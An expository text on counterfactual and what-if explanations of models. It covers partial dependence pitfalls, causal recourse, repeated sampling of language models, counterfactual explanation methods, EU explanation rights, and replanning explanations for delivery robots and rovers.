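A model will usually return an output for any combination of values, including combinations that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. To calculate partial dependence on pregnancy, a program sets every person in the dataset to "pregnant", including the men. The model returns an output for pregnant men, but it had no examples of them to learn from, so the output depends on how the learning method fills gaps in the data.

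Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with two closely correlated inputs, only the first of which affected the outcome. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 cases. Where there was plenty of data, the forest largely ignored the second input. But where one input was high and the other low, which almost never happened in the data, the second input changed the forest's predictions. The answer to a what-if question about such a case would correctly describe what the forest does, but give a false impression of the process it was trained to predict.

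Simple linear models, such as the loan rule, avoid this problem because each input has the same effect in every case, however unusual.

One precaution is to mark on each curve where the real case lies. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicted tasters' ratings of Portuguese white wines from their chemistry. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH increased, then rose, but none of those wines had a pH in the range where the rating rose. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the model carried over a trend from wines with more alcohol.

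*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends checking whether inputs depend on one another before drawing curves. It also warns that evenly spaced values can be unrealistic even when the inputs are independent. The What-If Tool uses ten evenly spaced values by default. In the census data, 90% of people had no capital gains while a few had gains of up to $100,000, so nine of the ten values would fall in a range that contains only 10% of the people.

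A dishonest developer can also use impossible cases to hide how a model behaves. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows how to manipulate partial dependence plots by exploiting averaging and unrealistic inputs. For example, a lender could change a model's outputs only for combinations of features that no applicant has. This would change the average curve without changing any real decision.

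Still, some strange inputs are worth testing. If a fraudster might submit an application with an impossible combination of values, the bank needs to know what the system would do with it.

### When one input affects another

Even a realistic edit to the input can give the wrong answer about what would happen if a person's circumstances changed. Suppose the loan applicant gets a raise of 10. Editing income alone gives a score of 50 − 30 = 20, which is enough for approval. But if each extra euro of income brings 0.2 euros of extra debt, perhaps because people who earn more buy bigger houses, the raise also increases debt from 15 to 17. The score is then 50 − 34 = 16, and the system still refuses the loan. The first calculation is correct for an application form on which only income is changed, but predicting the effect of an actual raise requires the second, which includes the added debt.

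These knock-on effects can also help an applicant. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Changing only the salary to $85,000 gives $210,000, which is still too low. But if people save 30% of their salary, the raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which adds another $15,000 to the total and brings it to $225,000.

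Working this out requires a *causal model*, a set of equations that each calculate one variable from its direct causes and a background term for everything else. For the loan applicant, the equation might be debt = 0.2 × income + U, where U covers other influences on debt, such as a past illness. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, and his colleagues proposed a three-step calculation:

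1. Infer the background conditions. The applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, so U = 15 − 8 = 7.
2. Make the change. Set income to 50, whatever normally determines it, and leave the equation for debt alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the change. Debt becomes 10 + 7 = 17, so the score is 50 − 34 = 16.

The first step makes the answer specific to this applicant. If U averages 4 across the population, a typical person with an income of 50 has a debt of 14 and a score of 22, which is enough for approval. This applicant has more debt than is typical for their income, and a raise doesn't remove the cause of that extra debt.

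Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera show that, in general, editing some inputs and leaving the rest unchanged correctly predicts the result of a real action only if the edited inputs don't affect the others. In this causal model, income affects debt but debt doesn't affect income. Editing one input is therefore enough to predict the result of a repayment, but not of a raise.

The second step also requires deciding whether the act replaces an existing process or adds to it. For example, an insulin injection adds to the insulin in a patient's blood but doesn't switch off the body's own regulation.

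The same issue affects curves. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) prove that partial dependence shows only the direct effect of an input, leaving out any effect that passes through other inputs. In their example, parental income P increases school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries S. Without random noise, the equations are F = 2P³ and S = F − P². When P is 1, F is 2 and S is 1. If P rises to 1.2 while funding stays at 2, S falls to 0.56. If funding rises too, S increases to about 2.02. For a model that had learned these equations perfectly, a partial dependence plot would show salaries falling as parental income rises, while a plot of the total effect would show them rising over this range.

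*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) still uses the three steps, applying them to advice for people who have received an unfavourable decision. But the steps require the user to know the equations themselves, not just which variables affect which, and to be able to work out the background terms from the observed values. The equations must also stay the same in the future, and the model must include every common cause of its variables. For instance, a medical career might bring both a high income and large student debts, so the two would rise together in the data even if a raise added no debt.

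Small errors in the equations can reverse the answer. If the applicant's raise is 15 and each extra euro of income adds 0.2 euros of debt, the score is 55 − 36 = 19, a refusal. If the true figure is 0.1, the score is 55 − 33 = 22, an approval. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, without knowing the true equations, nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will work. They suggest averaging over many plausible equations or estimating the average effect on similar people, but either method gives at best a probability of success.

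### When the same input gives different outputs

So far, rerunning the model on the same input has always given the same output. Language models usually choose each word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities they calculate, so their answers can change even if the prompt doesn't. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, and editing the prompt doesn't change that rate. If the experimenter compares one response to each version of the prompt, there is still a 50% chance that one will be a refusal and the other won't. To find out whether an edit matters, the experimenter has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without it.

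*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured such rates using 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model had to explain code containing a function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the experimenters renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

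An effect that large is obvious, but detecting smaller ones takes more samples. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the standard error of the measured rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 responses and 9 points with 30. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as having an effect only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. They also required the behaviour to occur in at least 30% of the original responses, because studying rarer behaviours takes more samples. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, where the behaviour that matters may occur only once in a thousand responses.

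The measurement also needs a fixed definition of the behaviour. In this study, a separate model answered the same yes/no question about every response, so differences in wording didn't count as differences in behaviour. The wording of the edit can also affect the result, since there are many ways to carry out an instruction such as "remove this character from the story". When an AI agent carried out the edits again from their descriptions, about 90% of the results replicated.

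Rates strictly between 0 and 100% are common. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used a similar procedure to build 4,520 questions about how often a model would show a behaviour after an edit, measured over ten responses. The answer was 0% for 1,608 questions and 100% for 328. For the other 2,584 (57%), the model showed the behaviour in only some of the ten responses, so a prediction of a single response could be wrong even if the predictor understood the model perfectly.

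A language model can give different responses to the same prompt even when random choice is turned off. At this setting, called temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The responses differed because the number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Thinking Machines fixed this with calculations that don't depend on the number of requests, and all 1,000 responses then matched, although the model ran more slowly.

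Some models' outputs vary more than others' when the same input is repeated. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the share of distinct outputs at temperature 0 was about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Even a perfectly repeatable test at temperature 0 would be a poor guide to a model used at a higher temperature.

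A rate describes what a model tends to do, but some questions are about a single response, such as whether a different prompt would have prevented a harmful answer yesterday. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) adapts Pearl's three steps to such questions. It treats the model as adding a random number to the score of each possible next word and choosing the word with the highest total. Suppose "yes" has a score of 1.0 and "no" has 0.5, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so the model answers "no". If a change raises the score of "yes" to 1.5 and the random numbers stay the same, the totals become 1.7 and 1.4, so the model answers "yes".

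In practice, the random numbers used to generate the original text are unknown, so the method samples ones that would have produced it, makes the change and generates the text again with them. Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to study changes to the model, but the same reasoning applies to an edited prompt. The result depends on their assumption about how the random choice works. Other mechanisms could give each word the same probability as theirs does but imply a different output after the change, and resampling would not show which mechanism is right.

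## What would have to change to get a different outcome?

A what-if question starts from a given change, but to find out what would have turned a refusal into an approval, a program has to search for a change that works. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 has a score (I − 2D) of 10 and needs 20. The applicant could reach 20 by raising income by 10, by cutting debt by 5, or by raising income by 2 and cutting debt by 4.

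A *counterfactual explanation* reports one change that would have led to a different outcome, such as "If your debt had been 10, we would have approved the loan." When several changes would work, the search usually chooses the smallest.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote this search as an optimisation problem, which many later methods adapt. The program looks for the input x′ that minimises

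λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is a penalty for missing y′. The second, d, is the distance between x and x′. λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance, and the program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to fit fixed data. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, so the same optimisation software can do both.

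For the loan applicant, let a be the rise in income and b the cut in debt. If d is the squared straight-line distance, the program minimises λ(10 − a − 2b)² + a² + b². With λ = 1, the best answer is a rise of about 1.7 and a cut of about 3.3, which gives a score of 18.3 and is still refused. With λ = 10, the score is 19.8. As λ grows, the answer approaches a rise of 2 and a cut of 4. Debt changes twice as much as income because each unit of debt moves the score twice as far. The search approaches the threshold from below, so anyone giving the applicant this advice should first round the changes up and check that the model approves the result.

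With a neural network, the search can get stuck at a *local minimum*, an answer that is better than any nearby but worse than one further away. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as alternatives.

### The answer depends on how distance is measured

The straight-line distance treats a thousand euros of income and a thousand euros of debt as equally hard to change. Other distance measures give different results. The table compares the three changes from the start of this section, with the smallest distance in each row in bold.

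| Measure of distance | Income +10 | Debt −5 | Income +2, debt −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 5 | **4.47** |
| Sum of the changes | 10 | **5** | 6 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its typical spread (12 for income, 4 for debt) | **0.83** | 1.25 | 1.17 |

The last row uses the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a starting point, with invented figures for the spread. They measure spread by the *median absolute deviation*, which is how far a typical person is from the median. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the answer easier to read.

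Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For each student, they searched for changes that would produce an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Plain squared distance counted a one-point change the same on both scales, so the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, far above any real one. With the recommended measure, the grade-point average stayed the same and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

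For both black students in the example, the search also changed race to white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. If the explanation hadn't mentioned race, the predictions could still have depended on it, because a counterfactual explanation covers only some of the inputs that matter.

### Several answers instead of one

The nearest answer may be useless to the person who gets it. An applicant who can't repay any debt this year might still be able to work more hours. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore proposed a method, DiCE, that searches for several answers at once. It minimises

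average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the real input − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity term rewards answers that differ from one another. For two answers a distance δ apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + δ)², so identical answers score 0, answers 1 unit apart score 0.75, and answers 3 units apart score about 0.94. For larger sets, DiCE calculates the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities.

DiCE also changes the penalty for missing the desired outcome. If a classifier approves anyone with a probability above 0.5, a squared penalty with a target of 1 keeps pushing the probability towards 1, so the suggested changes are larger than the person needs. DiCE stops applying the penalty once the output is safely over the threshold. After the search, it can undo small changes to numerical inputs as long as the outcome holds. Users can also limit the range of an input, forbid changes to it or give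 it more weight.

On four datasets, DiCE found nearly as many distinct, working answers as Mothilal and colleagues requested, up to ten per person. But varied answers lie further from the real input than the nearest ones do. A review from August 2026 still includes DiCE among the methods it describes for healthcare and finance (*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, 2026).

Some of DiCE's answers are absurd as advice. One model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school diploma and a service job earned no more than $50,000. One of DiCE's answers was that the model would have predicted more than $50,000 if she had been a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. This describes the model correctly and could help someone audit it for bias, but it doesn't help the woman.

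### Realistic cases and possible actions

A nearby input may not correspond to any real case. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same kind of search, run on an image classifier, finds *adversarial perturbations*, which are barely visible changes that make the classifier label an image differently. The changed images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones. Saying that the label would have been different if certain pixels had been slightly darker explains little.

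One remedy is to keep each input within the range found in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did with a model of diabetes risk. Stricter methods accept an answer only if the data contain many real cases like it.

Even a realistic answer may call for a change the person can't make. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a higher credit score. It is realistic because plenty of similar people have one, but applicants can't set their own score. They can only change things that affect it, such as their savings.

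Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build this requirement into the search. They define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. Their program looks for the easiest action a, from a list of permitted actions, that makes f(x + a) an approval. The list can rule out changing age, allow someone to gain a PhD but not lose one, and require a whole number of credit cards.

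They solve the problem with *integer programming*, a method for finding the best combination of discrete choices. For linear models, it either finds the easiest permitted action or proves that none exists. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second. For example, it could prove that the loan rule offers no recourse to someone who has an income of 15 and can't raise it. A failed search with Wachter and colleagues' method wouldn't prove this, because the search may have missed an answer.

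To produce several options, the program finds the easiest action, excludes the combination of inputs it changes, and searches again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a *flipset*.

A lender can use the same calculation to count the people a model would reject whatever they changed. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models on data about 30,000 credit-card customers, using a common technique to simplify each model to a different degree. The degree of simplification barely affected accuracy but greatly affected recourse. Some people had no way to get approved by the simplest models, because those models relied on whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Replacing that input with whether the person had *recently* defaulted would give those people a way to get approved.

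In another test, they trained a model without data from people under 35. The typical young adult had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles to get this model's approval, compared with 14 for a model trained on everyone, although both models approved the same share of applicants. An explanation written for one rejected applicant would not have revealed this gap.

These proofs work only for linear models. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest a linear approximation around the person's case, which may find a workable action but cannot prove that none exists.

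### Recourse when one change causes another

In the causal model introduced earlier, each extra unit of income brings 0.2 units of debt. If the applicant's income rises by r, the score becomes

(40 + r) − 2(15 + 0.2r) = 10 + 0.6r

Reaching 20 through a raise alone now takes about 16.7 instead of 10, while cutting debt by 5 is still enough. The nearest combination relies more on repayment, changing from a raise of 2 and a repayment of 4 to a raise of about 1.4 and a repayment of about 4.6.

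Karimi and colleagues include these knock-on effects in the search. Their program looks for the set of actions that takes the least effort, uses the causal model to work out what follows from them, and checks whether the classifier would approve the result. This can make the advice more reliable. It can also make it easier to follow, because some of the improvement comes without extra effort.

In one example, a classifier labelled a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months a credit risk. The earlier approach recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which according to its equations would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 rejected people, following the earlier advice required on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice for one type of classifier and 65% more for another.

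Those savings depend on the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues estimated by fitting straight lines to the data.

Wachter and colleagues left out causal models partly because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also had a different use in mind, helping people find mistakes in their records. If the lender recorded a debt of 15 when the true figure was 10, correcting the entry has no effect on income, so changing that input alone gives the right answer.

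### Hidden assumptions and possible replies

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that advice about what to change to get a different outcome depends on assumptions its supporters rarely defend.

They first question whether a change in an input corresponds to an action. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job. An applicant told to earn more might move to a better-paid job, which resets their time in the job and leads to another refusal. Waiting for a raise would improve both. Causal recourse can handle this if its causal model includes the right effects, but the applicant also has to know which inputs to leave unchanged. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing those inputs, or recommending a slightly larger change than necessary as a buffer.

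The distance measure is another weak point. It might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in a job when based on one lender's data, and $10,000 when based on another's. Neither figure measures how hard the change is for a particular person. DiCE lets people set their own weights and limits, which helps, though Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can state every constraint on their lives in advance. Offering several options leaves more of the judgement to the applicant.

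Advice that helps someone get a loan can also be bad for them. For example, a lender might advise an applicant to stay in their current job when they need the health insurance that comes with a new one. To avoid such advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to give advice in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

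They also worry that the model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, so that an applicant who overshoots the target does worse. Developers can prevent this by requiring the model's score to move in only one direction as an input rises. The advice may also lead to a loan with a higher interest rate than the applicant wanted, so the lender could let the applicant choose the target rate. Finally, the lender may retrain the model before the applicant has made the change. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose treating the explanation as a promise that the lender must honour.

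The objection that seems hardest to answer is that giving applicants more options makes the advice more useful but also reveals more of the model. If an applicant knows that the loan rule is linear and learns that either an income of 50 with a debt of 15 or an income of 40 with a debt of 10 would just be enough, they can draw a line through the two points and recover the rule exactly. Recovering a large model would take many more options. Ustun and colleagues propose calculating the minimum number needed, so that a company can judge the risk. But a company that limits its explanations for this reason also decides which options applicants see, and it may choose the ones that suit its own interests. Barocas and colleagues want companies to at least disclose how they generate explanations.

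Choosing the easiest change can also hide the main reason for a decision. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but these can be as vague as "length of residence". A counterfactual explanation is more precise, but it could list only a $5,000 rise in income when a characteristic the applicant can't change counted far more heavily against them. An applicant deciding whether to challenge the refusal needs to know about that characteristic, even if raising their income is the quickest way to get the loan.

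### Misleading an auditor

Auditors can use these searches to check whether a model makes recourse equally difficult for different groups. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues show in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a dishonest developer can train a model to pass such a check while secretly favouring one group. This is possible because many searches improve an answer step by step from a starting point, so a small difference in the input can produce a very different answer.

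In the experiments, the average change needed to get a different outcome usually looked similar in size for both groups. After a slight, deliberate alteration to the favoured group's data, the search found much smaller changes for that group, about half as large on German credit data and as little as one-twentieth as large on data for predicting violent crime. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so an accuracy test would not have exposed them.

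Slack and colleagues tested three defences. Adding random noise to the starting point almost eliminated the advantage in one test, but accuracy was about 75%, compared with 81% for an unmanipulated model. Using a smaller model also helped, but reduced accuracy by a similar amount. Searching over fewer inputs had little effect on accuracy, though it gives people fewer possible ways to get approved.

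The attack also assumes that the developer knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic, since regulators often publish their tests. They call for methods that guarantee the best answer. Ustun and colleagues' exact search already does this for linear models. Its result doesn't depend on a starting point, so this attack should not work on it.

### What European law requires

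In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that it does give people this right. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

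Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only an algorithm does not meet this requirement. The Court also says it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

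That wording allows a counterfactual explanation but doesn't always require one. It doesn't specify which data to vary or by how much, or whether the person must be able to make the change. It also concerns the decision already made, so it doesn't oblige a lender to approve someone who later follows the advice. For the loan rule, a suitable reply might be that the lender used income and debt, counted debt double, and would have approved the loan at a debt of 10.

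Companies can't avoid the duty simply by invoking trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Agence Europe reports in *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* that a later judgment limited the right of access itself, allowing a company to refuse a request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR.

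Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions about them based on most kinds of high-risk AI system, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers both fully automated decisions and those in which a person relied on the system's output. But it doesn't mention alternative outcomes, so a lender could arguably comply by explaining that a credit model produced a score and that high debt was the main reason for refusal, without saying what would have led to approval.

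It is less certain when loan applicants will be able to use this right. Article 86 has a start date of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus kept the Act's general start date in that month but postponed some obligations and categories of system. The European Commission had proposed delaying the full rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess loan applications, until December 2027, according to Euronews's *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the final law replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, a lender might argue that the right has no practical effect until the postponed rules apply. Someone refused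 a loan by a fully automated system in late 2026 therefore has a stronger case under the GDPR.

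## What would the plan be if a goal or constraint changed?

An AI planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions. It uses a *planning model*, which describes the starting state, the goals and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. People can read the finished plan to see what an agent will do next. To find out what it would do under other conditions, they can edit the model and run the planner again.

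Suppose a delivery robot has 100 units of battery and three possible stops:

| Stop | Battery needed | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 |
| B | 35 | 4 |
| C | 45 | 6 |

All three stops together need 120 units, so the robot has to leave one out. The best plan is A and C, which uses 85 units and is worth 11. If the robot must visit B, the planner chooses B and C, worth 10. If the robot must instead keep 20 units in reserve, it can use only 80. That is too few for A and C, so the best plan is again B and C.

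### Turning a question into a constraint

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) proposed replanning to answer questions such as "Why didn't you do something else?" In one of their examples, two rovers had to collect a rock sample, a soil sample and an image. The plan took 53 time units, and Rover 0 collected the rock sample. To find out why Rover 1 didn't collect it, they removed Rover 0's sampling action from the model and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 time units, and Rover 1 did everything.

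A user might then ask why Rover 0 was idle. When Fox and colleagues required Rover 0 to do at least one thing, the planner added a pointless drive. When they required it to achieve a goal other than taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan. Rover 0 couldn't reach the soil site and didn't have the right camera, so the rock sample was the only useful job it could do. Replanning showed the consequences of each change, but someone had to read the model to find out why Rover 0 couldn't do the other jobs.

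*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a general procedure for showing how a plan would change under a new constraint. A program converts the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the model and runs the same planner again. It then shows the old and new plans side by side, highlights actions that were added, removed or rescheduled, and gives the difference in cost. The user can add another constraint or go back to an earlier version.

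To force a visit to B, for example, the program adds the fact "has visited B" to the goals, and only a visit to B can make that fact true. To forbid the visit, it adds a fact that starts out true and becomes false if B is visited, and requires that fact to be true at the end. The planner doesn't need to change. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) argues that this matters in safety-critical work, where users would not accept an explanation from a planner or model other than the one they trust. It also matters for prediction, since another planner might choose a different plan.

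To find out what people ask, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. The method covers 151 of them:

| Question | Constraint | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | Leave it out | 75 |
| Why this action rather than that one? | Use the other one at that point | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | Include it | 17 |
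| Why does this action come before that one? | Reverse the order | 10 |
| Why is this action outside a certain time window? | Allow it only inside the window | 6 |
| Why does this action happen at this time? | Move it earlier or later by a set amount | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen in a certain time window? | Include it in the window | 2 |

These are all "why" questions, but the method answers them with the plan that would result if the system followed the user's preference, which is level 3 information.

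### What replanning costs, and when it misleads

The system has to plan again to answer each question. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 benchmark problems. The median extra planning time was under 4 seconds for every problem, although one question added almost two minutes. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. In a second test, they added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. With five minutes per plan, the planner could solve 20 of them with all 12 constraints.

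On the harder problems, adding a constraint often led to a better plan. A constraint only removes options, so the original plans in these cases can't have been the best possible. In one case, a random question about a plan that lasted about 256 time units led to a plan that lasted about 171.

This helps a user who wants a better plan, but it makes the comparison misleading. Suppose the delivery robot's planner stops searching early and returns A and B, worth 9. A user asks what would happen if the robot avoided a certain street, and the planner now finds A and C, worth 11. The user might conclude that avoiding the street improves deliveries, even if the street made no difference. Ties can cause the same confusion. If B were worth 5, A and C would tie with B and C at 11, and an irrelevant edit might switch the planner from one to the other. One safeguard is to score the new plan under the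 original model. If it scores at least as well as the old plan, the planner could have chosen it without the constraint.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way the user didn't intend. In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry need 20 minutes to store two pallets. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up a particular shelf, the planner produces a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets up the shelf but neither robot uses it. When Krarup and colleagues required the action to contribute to a goal, the plan took 29 minutes. Setting up the shelf therefore adds either 3 or 9 minutes, depending on what the user meant.

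Krarup and colleagues also tested the side-by-side display with 20 volunteers. People who saw the differences highlighted typically chose "somewhat agree" in response to statements that the explanations were satisfying, while those who saw the same plans without highlighting were typically neutral. Some volunteers wanted to know the logic behind an action as well as the alternative plan. The study measured satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether anyone became better at predicting the planner.

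### Finding which goals conflict

Two plans can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the user's question, so Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, describe what *every* plan with the requested feature has in common. If a user asks why the delivery robot doesn't visit B, the answer is that any plan that includes B must leave out A or C, which is true however many plans are equally good.

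To produce such answers, a program looks for *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*, which are sets of goals that the agent can't achieve together but could if it gave up any one of them. With 100 units of battery, the robot has one such set, {A, B, C}. Treating the 20-unit reserve as a fourth goal, R, adds a second set, {A, C, R}, which needs 40 + 45 + 20 = 105 units. The sets {A, B, R} and {B, C, R} need 95 and 100 units, so the robot can achieve either one.

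An operator who wants all four goals can then ask a backward question: what has to go? Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, answer it with *minimal correction sets*, the smallest sets of goals whose removal resolves every conflict. The robot has three:

- Drop A, which leaves stops worth 10 and the reserve.
- Drop C, which leaves stops worth 9 and the reserve.
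- Drop both B and the reserve, which leaves stops worth 11.

Dropping B alone isn't enough, because A, C and the reserve still conflict. The operator has to decide whether one extra point is worth losing the reserve. A smaller reserve might be a better compromise, since 15 units would leave exactly enough for A and C. But the method treats each goal as met or not met, so it finds this option only if someone adds "keep 15 units" as a separate goal.

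Finding every conflict can take a lot of computing. Eifler and colleagues' first method uses a planner to check whether all the goals are achievable together. If they aren't, it removes one goal at a time and tries again. The number of possible subsets grows quickly, from 16 for four goals to more than 500,000 for 19. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this repetition by exploring the possible states once and recording which goals are achievable together. In tests on 1,517 benchmark problems, with a budget of three-quarters of the best known plan's cost, its best new method found all the conflicts in 745 problems, compared with 522 for the earlier approach. A program can find these conflicts before anyone asks a question.

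### Do conflict explanations help people choose goals?

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested these explanations in three scenarios: a family's afternoon, package deliveries with limited fuel, and a rover's tasks on Mars. Each scenario had 13 to 15 desirable features, such as a completed delivery, each worth a fixed number of points. No plan could include them all. Participants chose which features to require, looked at the resulting plan and tried again, for up to 30 minutes. They received £5, plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high score.

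Each scenario had 100 participants, half of whom could ask why a plan lacked a feature. In the family scenario, this half scored significantly higher throughout. In the delivery scenario, their advantage was significant from 15 minutes onwards. In the rover scenario, which had 102 minimal conflicts compared with 25 and 37 in the others, the two halves' scores did not differ significantly overall.

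To score well, participants had to work out which features excluded one another, so the results are indirect evidence that the explanations improved their understanding. But the researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question. They applied no equivalent filter to the other group, so the explanation group may have contained more motivated people.

### Changing what the planner values

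A planner with several objectives often combines them into one score, with a weight for each. Changing a weight can change the plan. For the delivery robot, visiting B and C scores higher than visiting A and C once B is worth more than 5. Someone who wants the robot to visit B can therefore either require the visit or raise B's value.

Changing the weights can't produce every reasonable plan. Suppose the planner subtracts a penalty, w, for each unit of battery the robot uses. A and C then score 11 − 85w, B and C score 10 − 80w, and C alone scores 6 − 45w. A and C are best until w reaches 0.125. Above that, C alone is best, and above about 0.133 the robot does better to stay at its base. No value of w makes B and C the best plan, so someone who only adjusted the penalty would never see it, even though it was the best plan with a 20-unit reserve.

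*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses constraints to find such alternatives. In the paper, a robot has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people. The program requires one objective to improve by a set amount, finds the best plan that achieves this, and reports what would get worse. For example, a route might be 5 minutes shorter but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. In an experiment, people judged whether the robot's plan was the best one available for a given set of preferences. The explanations significantly improved their accuracy and confidence.

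### When the planning model is wrong

Suppose cold weather raises the delivery robot's battery use by a fifth, but nobody updates the model. Deliveries A and C now need 102 units. The planner will still choose them, so a user can correctly predict where the robot will head but wrongly expect it to complete both. Asking more what-if questions won't reveal the error, because the planner uses the same battery figures each time. Krarup and colleagues' program checks every new plan against the original model. This check can catch a badly written constraint, but not a wrong battery figure in the model itself.

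An agent discovers some errors while it is working. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software kept a list of the facts its remaining plan depended on. When the vehicle found at time 215 that two points on its route were not connected, the software could immediately report that a move planned for time 401 would fail and that the vehicle needed a new plan.

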